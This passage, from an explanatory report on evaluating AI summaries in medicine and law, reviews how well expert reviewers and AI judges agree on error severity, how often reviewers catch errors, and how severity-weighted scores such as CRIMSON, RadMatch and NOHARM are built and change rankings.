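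But doctors in the same specialty also disagree. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts, yet reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), pairs of physicians rated 1,387 cases for errors in history-taking, investigation, diagnosis and treatment. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.29.

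In law, the severity of an error can depend on the country. The deadline that ended Keith Bowles's appeal in the United States was absolute, but an English appeal court can extend the usual 21-day limit, so an English client whose summary gave the wrong deadline might only have to apply for an extension.

### How well AI judges grade severity

AI judges can match doctors on whether an answer is right. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, physicians and an AI judge classified 1,285 exchanges in which patients had asked an AI assistant about their procedures. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.85.

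Agreement on harm is much lower. Chen and colleagues compared ratings from the open model Qwen3.8-27B with the clinicians' final ratings. Kappa was 0.54 for the final diagnosis but 0.21 for whether a decision was potentially unsafe. The model rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. When the model predicted severe harm, the clinicians chose a lower grade 71% of the time.

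Some AI judges are too strict and others are too lenient, so lowering every AI severity grade wouldn't solve the problem. In *Judge-dependent safety gains*, an AI judge called 44% of answers unsafe, while the majority of physicians called 6.7% unsafe. But in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. On 50 answers, GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once.

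Choosing a judge only by its overall agreement with experts can also mean rejecting the one that finds the most harmful content. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open models on German clinical documents. In letters to cancer patients, the models found 13% to 90% of the clinically harmful content, depending on the model and prompt. The judge that found 90% had the lowest agreement with the experts, 0.52 on a statistic similar to kappa, compared with a median of about 0.84. It probably raised more false alarms.

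Tests in radiology mostly compare overall scores. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) had ten models score reports that experts had rated from 0 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts, with a Kendall's tau of 0.463. If there were no ties, this would mean it ordered about 73% of pairs of reports the same way the experts did, compared with 50% for guessing. CRIMSON, an existing score for chest X-ray reports, reached at most 0.295 in the team's tests. With an older prompt, letting Opus reason for longer lowered its tau from 0.449 at the low reasoning setting to 0.200 at the high one.

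These results are only indirect evidence about severity, because a judge can rank whole reports reasonably well while misgrading individual errors. Bologna and colleagues also found that the judges tended to miscount errors such as omissions, and a judge can't grade the severity of an omission it misses. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission.

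Telling a model how much worse one mistake is than another may not help either. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked four older open models to classify 768 patients as being at high or low risk of diabetes. The prompts stated the cost of missing a case relative to a false alarm, with ratios from 20:1 to 1:20. A model should have leaned further towards "high" as missed cases became more costly, and further towards "low" as false alarms did. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording did both. These involved the two larger models, and both models failed when the researchers rephrased the instruction.

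Information about which error was stated to be worse was detectable inside all four models, so they seem to have encoded it without using it properly. Following an instruction to treat a wrong dose as 25 times as bad as a misspelt name requires a similar skill. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need to test this before relying on such a prompt.

### Tests with lawyers

No published test seems to have asked several lawyers to grade the severity of the same errors in AI summaries. The nearest studies measure agreement on other questions:

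| Source | What reviewers judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) | Whether a case supports the claim that cites it | 90% on one set of ten citations |
| *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026) | Which of nine types of error an AI answer about Vietnamese law contains | Kappa 0.72 |
| *JUDGEBERT* (2025) | Whether a simplified text keeps its legal meaning | Alpha 0.10 |

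As in medicine, agreement is lowest on the question that requires the most judgment. Agreement also varied among the five legal experts who reviewed summaries of court judgments in *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025). They found completeness easier to assess than some other qualities and differed slightly on what counts as an error in legal reasoning.

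Lawyers can judge the same omission very differently. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached an acceptable conclusion but didn't name the provision that decided the case. One examiner gave the answer 1 point for that reason. Another also noticed the omission but considered the provision implicit and gave 7, and a third gave 8. Three AI judges agreed with one another far more closely, giving between 5.5 and 6.

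AI judges may be more useful for comparing models than for grading individual answers. *LegalScope* (2026) compared AI scores with those of two practising Chinese lawyers on 280 answers about real cases. The correlation was 0.31 for individual answers but 0.70 for models' average scores over ten questions.

### What to do about disagreement

A written guide that describes each level of severity may improve agreement. Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details without a guide, and the models' kappa was 0.18. Two models with a guide reached 0.66, but they were a different pair grading different details, so the guide may not explain the whole difference. Two clinicians who used the guide on separate samples matched the existing grade in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one level away.

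But the guide didn't remove the clinicians' personal tendencies. In Fox and colleagues' scribe audit, one clinician disagreed with four of the existing grades and rated the error as more serious each time, while the other disagreed with three and always rated the error as less serious. Guides also take time to write, and can lead reviewers to agree on the wrong thing. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that guides can narrow towards whatever is easy to label reliably. When Bologna and colleagues added a scoring formula or guide to an AI judge's prompt, its scores usually correlated less with the experts' scores than when it used their simpler prompt.

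Adjudication, in which another expert settles disputes, is more expensive. Chen and colleagues sent a decision to a senior physician if the three harm ratings differed by two or more levels, if the validity ratings were at opposite extremes, or if an annotator disputed a critical action. About 315 decisions, or 23%, needed this extra review. The rule seems to have caught most of the decisions that needed adjudication, since random checks of the others changed 2% of the verdicts that mattered. Cecil and Freedman paid their medical experts $130 an hour.

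Requiring consensus can also exclude real errors from the count. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed each case. A consensus rule lowered the share of AI reports counted as having a critical error from 4.6% to 3.1%. The rule may have excluded false alarms, or critical errors that only one radiologist noticed.

Abou Mrad and colleagues would settle some disagreements and preserve others. If reviewers disagree about whether a note includes an instruction to seek emergency care, one of them must be wrong. But good doctors can differ on whether the note is complete enough, and in that case Abou Mrad and colleagues would report the range of opinions. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), a study of French court decisions, supports preserving such disagreements. Models raised 1.7 times as many false alarms on passages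 where legal experts had disagreed. An evaluator could score each system separately using each reviewer's grades. The drawbacks are that every error needs several reviewers and there may be no clear winner.

Using fewer severity levels is the easiest option, but it hides the difference between an unnecessary blood test and a stroke, and it may not even produce agreement. In a pilot, ten of Chen and colleagues' annotators rated the same 50 errors, and kappa was only 0.16 on the yes-or-no question of whether the potential harm was at least moderate.

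### How much agreement a severity weight needs

Researchers who measure agreement with alpha often want a value of 0.8, or at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.651 among three legal experts who judged the same documents against the EU's AI Act, and describes this as too low for strong conclusions. Severity weights can be useful with less agreement than this, because they only have to work better than counting every error equally.

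A simple model gives a rough threshold. Suppose each reviewer's grade is the error's true severity plus random noise, where σ²ₜ is the variance of true severity between errors and σ²ₑ the variance of the noise. The agreement between reviewers is then

$$R = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

which kappa or alpha for a severity scale roughly estimates. Giving every error the average weight produces a mean squared error of σ²ₜ, and using the average grade of *k* reviewers produces one of σ²ₑ/*k*. The grades are therefore better than a plain count when

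$$R > \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Reviewers' grades add more information than noise if alpha is above 0.50 with one reviewer, 0.25 with three or 0.20 with four. Alpha for harm was 0.23 in Chen and colleagues' study, so one clinician would not be enough, three would fall just short and four would be enough.

Grades can still be useful when agreement is weaker, if the evaluator moves each weight towards the average. For example, if *R* is 0.23 with one reviewer and the average weight is 8, an error graded 25 would count as 8 + 0.23 × (25 − 8), or about 12.

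Averaging over many errors reduces random noise, which may be why the *LegalScope* correlation was so much higher for whole models. But averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. If several AI judges all underrate omissions, they could agree almost perfectly and still favour the system that leaves out the most.

Rare critical errors need to be graded with extra care because their weights are large. Suppose two of 100 errors are critical, and a reviewer recognises both but also calls 3% of the others critical. That adds about three false critical errors, so if each critical error has a weight of 25, about 75 of the 125 critical points come from false ones. Two reviewers like this would agree on 94% of the errors, but their kappa would be only about 0.39. Having a second expert check just the five errors graded critical would remove most of the false ones with little extra work, but it wouldn't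 catch a critical error that the first reviewer had called minor.

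## Do human reviewers catch the serious errors?

An expert who grades an error already knows it exists, but a doctor signing a note or a lawyer relying on a summary has to find it first. In the expected-harm formula, *u* is the chance that nobody notices the error, and it can vary as much between errors as severity does.

Some errors are easy to spot. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, give the example of a draft that listed the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump" twice a day, which the clinician changed to 500 mg. But in the Davis scribe pilot, one of the errors that Taylor and colleagues' physicians gave the highest harm rating was a false statement that the patient should continue their current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Doctors write that instruction every day, so one skimming the note could easily miss the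 mistake.

*OmitEHR* (2026), a study of software that detects omissions, points out that there is no fixed list of claims to check when looking for them. This makes omissions harder to spot, and the reviewer usually has to return to the source.

### Catch rates in medicine

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some with planted errors. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. This result may not apply to a summary of a 200-page record. A patient's message is usually short, and a physician has probably just read it before checking the reply, which may make omissions easier to notice.

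In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians checked AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays with the source open. Without help, they highlighted 50.4% of the omissions GPT-5 had identified and removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences. One clinician found 70% of the omissions and another 20%. Some of the omissions counted as missed may be differences of opinion, because only about 15% of the sentences the clinicians highlighted were on GPT-5's list. But the clinicians co-wrote the paper and had instructions to look for missing content, so a busy doctor might find less.

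The team also tested software that flags likely omissions and hallucinations. Together, the flags and the clinicians' own highlights covered 79.0% of the omissions. The clinicians' own detection rate rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. Even so, the edited summaries were no more complete than those edited without flags, at least according to GPT-5.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul edited the same 50 discharge drafts from a small model based on Llama 3. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the error, but the least experienced left it in. The physicians had already written their own notes on the same cases that day, which probably helped them catch it. With one error and six reviewers, the true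 catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%.

Radiologists often catch more errors when that is their only task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues inserted errors, such as omissions and left-right confusions, into 200 reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones caught 80.0%. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, residents caught 51.6% and 53.1% of errors, while more experienced radiologists caught 68.8–93.8%. Neither study tested radiologists on AI drafts.

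None of these rates separates serious errors from trivial ones, so two reviewers with the same rate can differ in how many serious errors they catch. If a set of summaries contains 95 trivial errors and five serious ones, a reviewer who catches 57 trivial errors and three serious ones scores 60%, and so does a reviewer who catches 60 trivial errors and no serious ones. The Seoul audit gives only a hint of how serious the omissions in its drafts were. There were six, but the physicians' own notes left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases, so those items probably weren't vital.

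### What doctors change before signing

Edits to real notes show what doctors notice, but not what they miss. In the Davis pilot, doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words, and the average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, but an unedited note may have needed no changes, or the doctor may not have read it.

Taylor and colleagues measured editing and serious errors in separate samples, so nobody knows how many of the unedited notes contained a serious error. If doctors had left these notes unedited as often as any others, about eight notes in 1,000 would have entered the record unchanged with a serious error. The real figure may be lower, since doctors presumably fix the serious errors they spot. But this calculation leaves out notes in which the doctor corrected a typing mistake and missed a wrong dose.

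When doctors do edit, they mostly change clinical content. Guo and colleagues classified 713 edits to 200 notes at another Californian hospital system. Of these edits, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% involved symptoms and 27.3% involved medication, and only 4.1% changed how certain a statement sounded. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that doctors edit the assessment and plan most heavily. The Tortus audit found more major hallucinations in the plan than in any other section, so doctors may be focusing on the right part of the note.

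Doctors also restore some lost caveats. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when doctors replaced text in AI drafts, they added expressions of doubt more often than they removed them. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted 2,274. They may have been filling in omissions or adding test results that arrived after the conversation.

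Editing doesn't always improve a note. In the Seoul study, independent physicians who didn't know which version they were reading rated the unedited drafts slightly higher than the edited ones for completeness (4.34 versus 4.23 out of 5) and correctness (4.45 versus 4.38).

The best evidence that review works comes from an older technology, speech recognition. According to the 2026 review *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The same reviewer might catch fewer errors from a language model, because those mistakes usually fit the sentence, while speech recognition often produces a wrong word that makes no sense in context.

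### Relying too much on the draft

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort. Adding a missing fact to a summary takes more effort than deleting a false one, because the reviewer has to find the fact and write a sentence about it.

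Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *Editing with AI*, where nine eye surgeons in India edited GPT-4o's answers to questions about cataract surgery. The surgeons changed only 34 of 144 drafts. One draft told patients to wait a week before washing their hair in the bath. A surgeon who would have said two weeks left it alone because it was "not completely wrong". But other surgeons rated the edited drafts as harmful only 7 times, compared with 14 times for answers written from scratch, so relying on a draft can be safer than working without one even when it lets errors through.

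Links to the source may not be enough for reviewers to catch serious errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested how physicians used AI advice on medical questions. When physicians had the right answer and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own 92% of the time if the advice had no citation, but only 35% if it had one. Citations also made them more willing to accept correct advice. A page reference after every sentence of a summary could similarly make readers more willing to accept what it says, right or wrong, even if they never open the pages.

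### Lawyers and judges

The legal evidence consists of incidents. We can't calculate a catch rate from them because nobody counts the errors that lawyers correct before filing, but they do show several ways checking fails.

In May 2025, Latham & Watkins, the law firm defending Anthropic in a copyright case, told the court that it had used Claude to format a citation in an expert's statement. Claude gave the wrong title and authors for a real article, although the link, journal and year were correct. The firm had checked the citations by hand and missed the error.

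In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that named parties who weren't in the case and misquoted the state law in dispute. Wingate later told the US Senate that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to gather information from the case file, and that the court had issued the draft before its usual review. For the 2026 brief with seven bad quotations, described earlier, checking failed at a later stage, when the lawyer filed the AI's corrections without reading them.

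The deposition tool by Farzi and colleagues is meant to make such checks easier. A language model turns the transcript into a list of short facts, called nuggets, each with the page and line numbers that support it. Another model marks each fact as fully present in the summary (2), partly present (1) or missing (0). It also checks whether each of the summary's citations is accurate and supports the whole claim. A lawyer can click on a missing fact, read the testimony and decide whether to add it. The tool can also show two summaries side by side and highlight the facts that only one includes.

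The team built the prototype with nine public transcripts that averaged about 3,760 lines, or roughly 150 pages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku checked them. The paper reports no test with lawyers, so it doesn't show whether the tool helps them find more errors or saves them time. It gives no figures for how complete or accurate the lists of facts are. If the model leaves a witness's retraction off the list, the tool can't report it as missing from the summary, and the lawyer may be more confident in the summary than without the tool. The list doesn't rank facts by importance, though the team plans to let lawyers mark some as vital.

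Fox and colleagues ran a proper test of a similar method in medicine, with modest results. They had AI models list the facts in a consultation and check each one against the note. One version flagged 24.6% of notes with a planted omission and falsely flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both performed poorly when the omitted fact still appeared under another heading in the note.

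### A milder error that does more harm

This table applies the catch rates to an example with invented numbers. It covers two errors, each occurring in one discharge summary out of 100. The first changes 8 units of insulin to 800. The second leaves out that a patient on a new water tablet needs a potassium test within a week.

| Error | *p* | *u* | *h* | *s* | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
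| 800 units of insulin | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1,000 | **0.04** |
| Missing potassium test | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 200 | **0.09** |

The insulin error is five times as severe as the missing test, and more likely to cause harm if a doctor acts on it. But nearly every doctor would notice the insulin error, so the missing test has more than twice the expected harm.

The ranking depends on who checks the summary and how. If the reviewer opens the source and misses half of the omissions, as the unaided clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study did on average, the expected harm of the missing test falls to 0.05, which is still higher than that of the insulin error. If the reviewer does only as well as the worst of those clinicians, it is 0.08, and if the reviewer does as well as the best, it is 0.03, which is lower than that of the insulin error. A measured catch rate is therefore much more useful here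 than a detectability rating of 4 out of 5.

### What checking costs

A thorough check can use up the time the draft saves. These figures are medians for the Seoul notes and means for the eye surgeons' answers.

| Task | Writing from scratch | Reviewing or editing an AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency discharge notes | 69.5 seconds | 32.0 seconds |
| Answers to patients, all drafts | 52.0 seconds | 27.9 seconds |
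| Answers to patients, only drafts that the surgeon changed | 52.0 seconds | 50.2 seconds |

The eye surgeons saved time almost entirely on the drafts they did not edit. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) likewise reports that errors and unnecessary detail in AI replies can give doctors more editing to do.

For the 248 emergency scribe notes, the researchers estimated that typing the final text would take 17.4 hours and reading the AI drafts 3.1 hours. Typing the words that doctors added would take another 5.8 hours at the same speed. The scribe would therefore save about two minutes per note, and if doctors spent longer than that looking for errors, it would save no time.

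Summaries of long records are harder to check because the reader hasn't seen the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took over seven minutes to read a simulated patient record. A standard appointment with an English family doctor lasts ten minutes. Reading a one-minute summary instead of the record would save about six minutes, but that time is lost if the clinician has to read the whole record to check the summary.

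Flagging sentences reduces how much doctors have to read, but it helps least with long records, where they need the help most. In Bedi and colleagues' longest hospital records, which averaged 359 sentences, the software had to flag about 236 sentences to meet its target for catching omissions. At the clinicians' pace of 8.4 seconds per sentence, reading everything would take 50 minutes, and reading only the flagged sentences would take 33.

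A doctor with two minutes can instead compare only the medication, allergies and follow-up instructions with the source. That check would catch the missing potassium test, if the original instructions list it, but not a cancer diagnosis missing from the patient's history.

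## How is a severity-weighted score built, and does it change rankings?

Doctors check one summary at a time, but a hospital choosing between two products has to compare hundreds from each. A severity-weighted score turns each summary into a number that depends more on dangerous errors than on trivial ones. Building one takes five steps:

1. Split the summary into separate facts, and do the same for the source document or for a reference summary by an expert.
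2. Match the two lists. A summary fact with no match may be a hallucination, and a source fact with no match may be an omission.
3. Classify each mismatch, for example as a wrong dose or a dropped caveat, and discard harmless rewording.
4. Give each error a severity weight.
5. Add up the weighted errors, usually with an adjustment for length or for how much important content there was.

The weights apply only at step 4, so they can't help with an error that an evaluator missed earlier. *When Rubrics Fail* examined this problem in rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet. On three medical benchmarks, it compared the scores of original answers with those of copies containing clinically meaningful errors, and the most common result was a tie. A rubric covers only the points its writers foresaw, so any other error effectively has a weight of zero.

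The score also depends on whether a summary is checked against an expert's reference summary or the full record. A reference summary is much shorter, which makes matching easier, but any true fact the expert left out will look like a hallucination.

### How CRIMSON works

The most detailed severity-weighted score for medical text comes from radiology. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, March 2026) describes a way to score AI-written chest X-ray reports against a radiologist's report on the same X-ray. The AI models write these reports from images, so they aren't document summaries.

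GPT-5.2 lists the abnormal findings in both reports and gives each one a weight, following a guideline that the team developed with chest radiologists.

| Significance | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax (trapped air that compresses the heart and lungs) |
| Actionable but not urgent | 0.5 | Moderate pleural effusion (fluid around a lung) |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Cervical rib (an extra rib at the base of the neck) |
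| Expected or benign | 0 | Age-related wear in the spine |

The weight depends on the patient's age and the reason for the X-ray, if the model is given them. Calcium in the aorta is normal in a 75-year-old, so it gets a weight of 0. In a 25-year-old it is unusual enough that it may need investigating, so it can get 0.5.

The model then looks for false findings, missing findings and errors in the details of findings that appear in both reports. It checks eight kinds of detail, including location, size and certainty. An error in a detail gets a penalty of 0.5 if it could change the patient's treatment and 0 if not. Naming the wrong lung counts, but confusing two positions within the same lobe doesn't. A measurement error counts if it is more than 2 mm for a nodule smaller than 6 mm, or more than 4 mm for a larger one.

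A finding with weight *w* that appears in both reports earns a credit of

$$c = w \times \frac{w}{w + e}$$

where *e* is the sum of the penalties for its details. If *C* is the total credit, *F* the total weight of the false findings and *W* the total weight of the findings in the radiologist's report, the score is

$$S = \frac{C - F}{W}$$

A perfect report scores 1. A report that wrongly calls everything normal scores 0, because it earns no credit and contains no false findings. If *F* is larger than *C*, the score is −*A*/(1 + *A*), where *A* = *F* − *C*, which approaches −1 as *A* grows but never reaches it. When the radiologist reported no findings with a nonzero weight, a report with no false findings scores 1 and any other report scores below 0.

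The partial credit can be generous, since a report that puts a tension pneumothorax on the wrong side still earns 0.67 out of 1. Baharoon and colleagues reason that such a report still draws the radiologist's attention to the problem, which makes sense for a draft read beside the X-ray. But a ward doctor reading a discharge summary may not have the X-ray open, and the mistake could lead to a needle in the healthy lung.

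### What carries over to summaries

The steps would work for summaries, as would adjusting the weights for context. In a contract summary, for example, an exception for breaches of patient data might get a weight of 1 when the client is a clinic and 0.25 when the client holds no patient data.

The rule about normal findings is harder to transfer. CRIMSON leaves them out because radiologists differ in how many they mention, and counting them would add noise. But a patient's denial of a symptom can be vital in a visit note. If the patient said they had no thoughts of suicide and the note omits this, the next doctor won't know whether anyone asked.

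Another difficulty is that most of a 200-page hospital record doesn't belong in a summary, whereas a radiologist's report contains mostly things the radiologist thought worth reporting. The severity guideline would also need rewriting. Baharoon and colleagues say that even other types of scan would need new criteria, and a medication list or a lease has much less in common with a chest X-ray than those scans do.

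### A case in which weighting reverses the ranking

Suppose the radiologist's report lists a tension pneumothorax, a moderate effusion and a cervical rib, so *W* is 1.75. Report A omits only the pneumothorax, and Report B omits the effusion and the rib. Neither contains a false finding.

A ranks higher on a plain error count, with one error to B's two. CRIMSON ranks B higher, scoring it 0.57 (1/1.75) and A 0.43 (0.75/1.75). Most doctors would also rank B higher, because a tension pneumothorax can kill within minutes.

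The result depends on the weights. If the other weights stay the same, B scores higher only when the urgent weight is above 0.75. This table shows the formula's results with other sets of weights.

| Weights for pneumothorax, effusion and rib | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, 1:1:1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Urgent weight lowered, 0.6:0.5:0.25 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| CRIMSON, 1:0.5:0.25 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
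| *First, do NOHARM*, 24:8:1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Translation (MQM), 25:5:1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

CRIMSON's weights separate severe errors from minor ones far less than the other two published sets do. Four missed cervical ribs count as much as one missed tension pneumothorax, which is hard to defend.

Dividing by *W* causes a different problem when an evaluator averages scores over many patients. If a cervical rib is the only abnormality and the report misses it, the score is 0, which is lower than the 0.43 for Report A, which missed an emergency. A model could therefore lose more of its average score for overlooking a harmless rib than for overlooking a collapsed lung. Adding up the weighted errors without dividing avoids this, because the missed rib adds 0.25 to the total and the missed collapsed lung adds 1.

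### Does weighting agree better with radiologists?

Baharoon and colleagues tested CRIMSON on reports in which six radiologists had counted the clinically significant errors. In one set of 50 cases, CRIMSON's unweighted error count had a Kendall's tau of 0.73 with the radiologists' count. Weighting the errors raised tau to 0.78. If ties are ignored, the weighted score ranked about 89% of pairs of reports in the same order as the radiologists' count, up from about 87% without weighting.

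The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.61–0.83 and 0.67–0.86). Weighting also raised tau in the other three sets, by 0.04 to 0.08, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But all four sets used the same 50 reference reports, so they aren't independent tests.

The radiologists' count is also a poor target for testing weights, because every significant error adds one to it, whether the error is a missed tension pneumothorax or a missed nodule. A score can agree better with such a count just by giving less weight to trivial errors, so better agreement doesn't show that an urgent finding should count exactly twice as much as an actionable one. Li and colleagues reanalysed the counts and found that the radiologists also often disagreed with one another about significant errors.

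The final CRIMSON score, after division by *W*, did worse than the plain count in all four sets, with a tau of 0.61 to 0.71. This is partly because the radiologists' count is not divided in this way.

The team's other tests are harder to interpret. CRIMSON passed all 30 test cases that the team developed with three radiologists, while no rival passed more than ten. But the cases illustrate principles on which the team built CRIMSON, such as giving no credit for mentioning normal findings. In a larger test, three radiologists gave overall ratings to 100 pairs of reports, and CRIMSON agreed with their preferences more closely than any rival did. However, it agreed only weakly with experts in Bologna and colleagues' separate tests, described earlier.

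### When the weights can't change the winner

If one system makes fewer errors than another at every level of severity, it ranks higher whatever the weights are. Weights can change the ranking only if each system makes fewer errors than the other at some level.

The audit by Asgari and colleagues provides real examples. This table shows the major errors in the 25 notes from each of three prompts.

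| Prompt | Major hallucinations | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 24 |
| 8 | 1 | 10 |
| 11 | 2 | 0 |

Prompt 8 beats prompt 3 with any weights. Choosing between prompts 8 and 11 involves a trade-off, because prompt 8 produced one fewer hallucination but ten more omissions. If a major hallucination has weight *a* and a major omission has weight *b*, prompt 8 is better only when

$$a + 10b < 2a$$

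which means that *a* must be more than ten times *b*. Few doctors would accept that ratio as a general rule, so prompt 11 wins without anyone having to agree on exact weights. Prompt 11 also had fewer minor omissions, 54 to prompt 8's 74.

The calculation assumes that the errors within each group are about equally serious. If prompt 11's two hallucinations were both fatal doses and prompt 8's ten omissions were all blood tests that the next doctor would order anyway, the result could change. The team also refined its prompts on the same 25 consultations, so prompt 11 might do worse on new ones.

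Other comparisons are much closer. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omissions, scores the harm from what a model leaves out separately from the harm in what it says. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful statements, and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.85 and 0.48. If both kinds of harm count equally, GPT-5.2 has the lower total, 1.22 to 1.33. DeepSeek has the lower total if harm from omissions counts more than about 1.4 times as much, and reasonable people could choose weights on either side of that ratio.

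Small differences between weights usually have little effect, because the score stays close to a plain average. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) gives numerical accuracy and medical safety 1.25 times the weight of its other five criteria. Using equal weights instead changed the gap between the systems only from 0.103 to 0.109 on a two-point scale.

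### RadMatch's tiers

A score can also separate errors by severity without weighting them. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, September 2026) sorts errors in AI radiology reports into four tiers: critical, urgent, notable and routine. Its main score is the number of errors in the top three tiers, and it also records every finding and its tier.

RadMatch includes normal findings. If a doctor orders a CT scan to look for a blood clot in the lungs and the AI report omits "no pulmonary embolism", that is a critical error because it leaves the doctor's question unanswered. CRIMSON wouldn't count the omission as an error. RadMatch is therefore a better model for visit notes, where a symptom the patient denies can be as important as one they report.

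In the pneumothorax example, RadMatch would probably count one significant error in each report, since it would probably class the cervical rib as routine. The reports would tie on the main score, but the record would show that only Report A had missed something critical.

Sorting errors into tiers avoids having to decide how many effusions equal a pneumothorax, but evaluators still have to decide which errors are significant. Three radiologists checked RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but moved 25 of the 100 it had rated significant to a lower tier, including 21 that they considered insignificant. Radiologists agreed much less on the number of significant errors in a CT report (tau 0.40) than on the total number of errors (0.69).

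Corbière and colleagues also tested whether leaving out routine errors improved agreement with radiologists on 300 CT reports.

| What RadMatch counted | Tau with radiologists' significant errors | Tau with radiologists' total errors |
|---|---|---|
| Significant errors only | **0.45** | 0.40 |
| All errors | 0.38 | **0.53** |

Each count agreed best with the radiologists' count of the same thing. Whether accounting for severity improves a score therefore depends partly on what the evaluator compares the score with, as it did in the CRIMSON test.

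Counting false and missed findings equally can also rank a report that misses every cancer above reports written by AI models. Corbière and colleagues compared AI models with a fixed template that describes every scan as normal. In 38 of 41 tests on CT scans, the model made a significantly higher number of serious errors than the template, usually because it reported more false findings than correct ones. If a missed cancer counted several times as much as a false alarm, some of those models might overtake the template.

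### NOHARM's severity-weighted F1

*First, do NOHARM* scores medical advice, but its method could also work for summaries. Three physicians rated each possible action in a case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the advice should include the action, and a rating of 3 or less means it shouldn't. A 9 is for actions that could cause severe harm if a doctor left them out, and a 1 is for actions that could cause severe harm if a doctor carried them out.

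The score combines precision *P*, the weighted share of the recommended actions that were appropriate, and recall *R*, the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the advice included:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a case has four appropriate actions. Omitting one could cause severe harm (weight 24), omitting another moderate harm (8), and omitting either of the other two mild harm (1 each). Neither of these answers recommends anything inappropriate:

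| Answer | F1 with equal weights | F1 with severity weights |
|---|---|---|
| Includes everything except the most important action | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Includes only the most important action | 0.40 | 0.83 |

For a summary, facts would replace actions, so recall would measure omissions and precision would measure hallucinations. The drawback is that adding correct facts raises precision even though an invented fact remains just as dangerous. If a summary has ten correct facts and one invented fact, all with a weight of 24, its precision is 0.91. Ten more correct facts of the same weight would raise it to 0.95.

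The developers chose the lowest weights that met their target for a stable ranking of models. This makes the ranking less sensitive to small, arbitrary choices, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The score also depends on how the physicians' ratings are combined. An action counts as severe only if all three physicians agree, so one dissent can cut its weight from 24 to 8.

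### Testing the score itself

Li and colleagues proposed three tests for any score of medical reports. The score should fall sharply when a report contains a dangerous error, stay nearly the same when only the wording differs, and keep falling as errors become more serious.

The word-overlap scores described earlier failed the first two tests, and GREEN, which uses a language model to count clinically significant errors, did little better. It averaged 74.3 out of 100 for rewrites with a harmful error and 74.8 for harmless rewrites.

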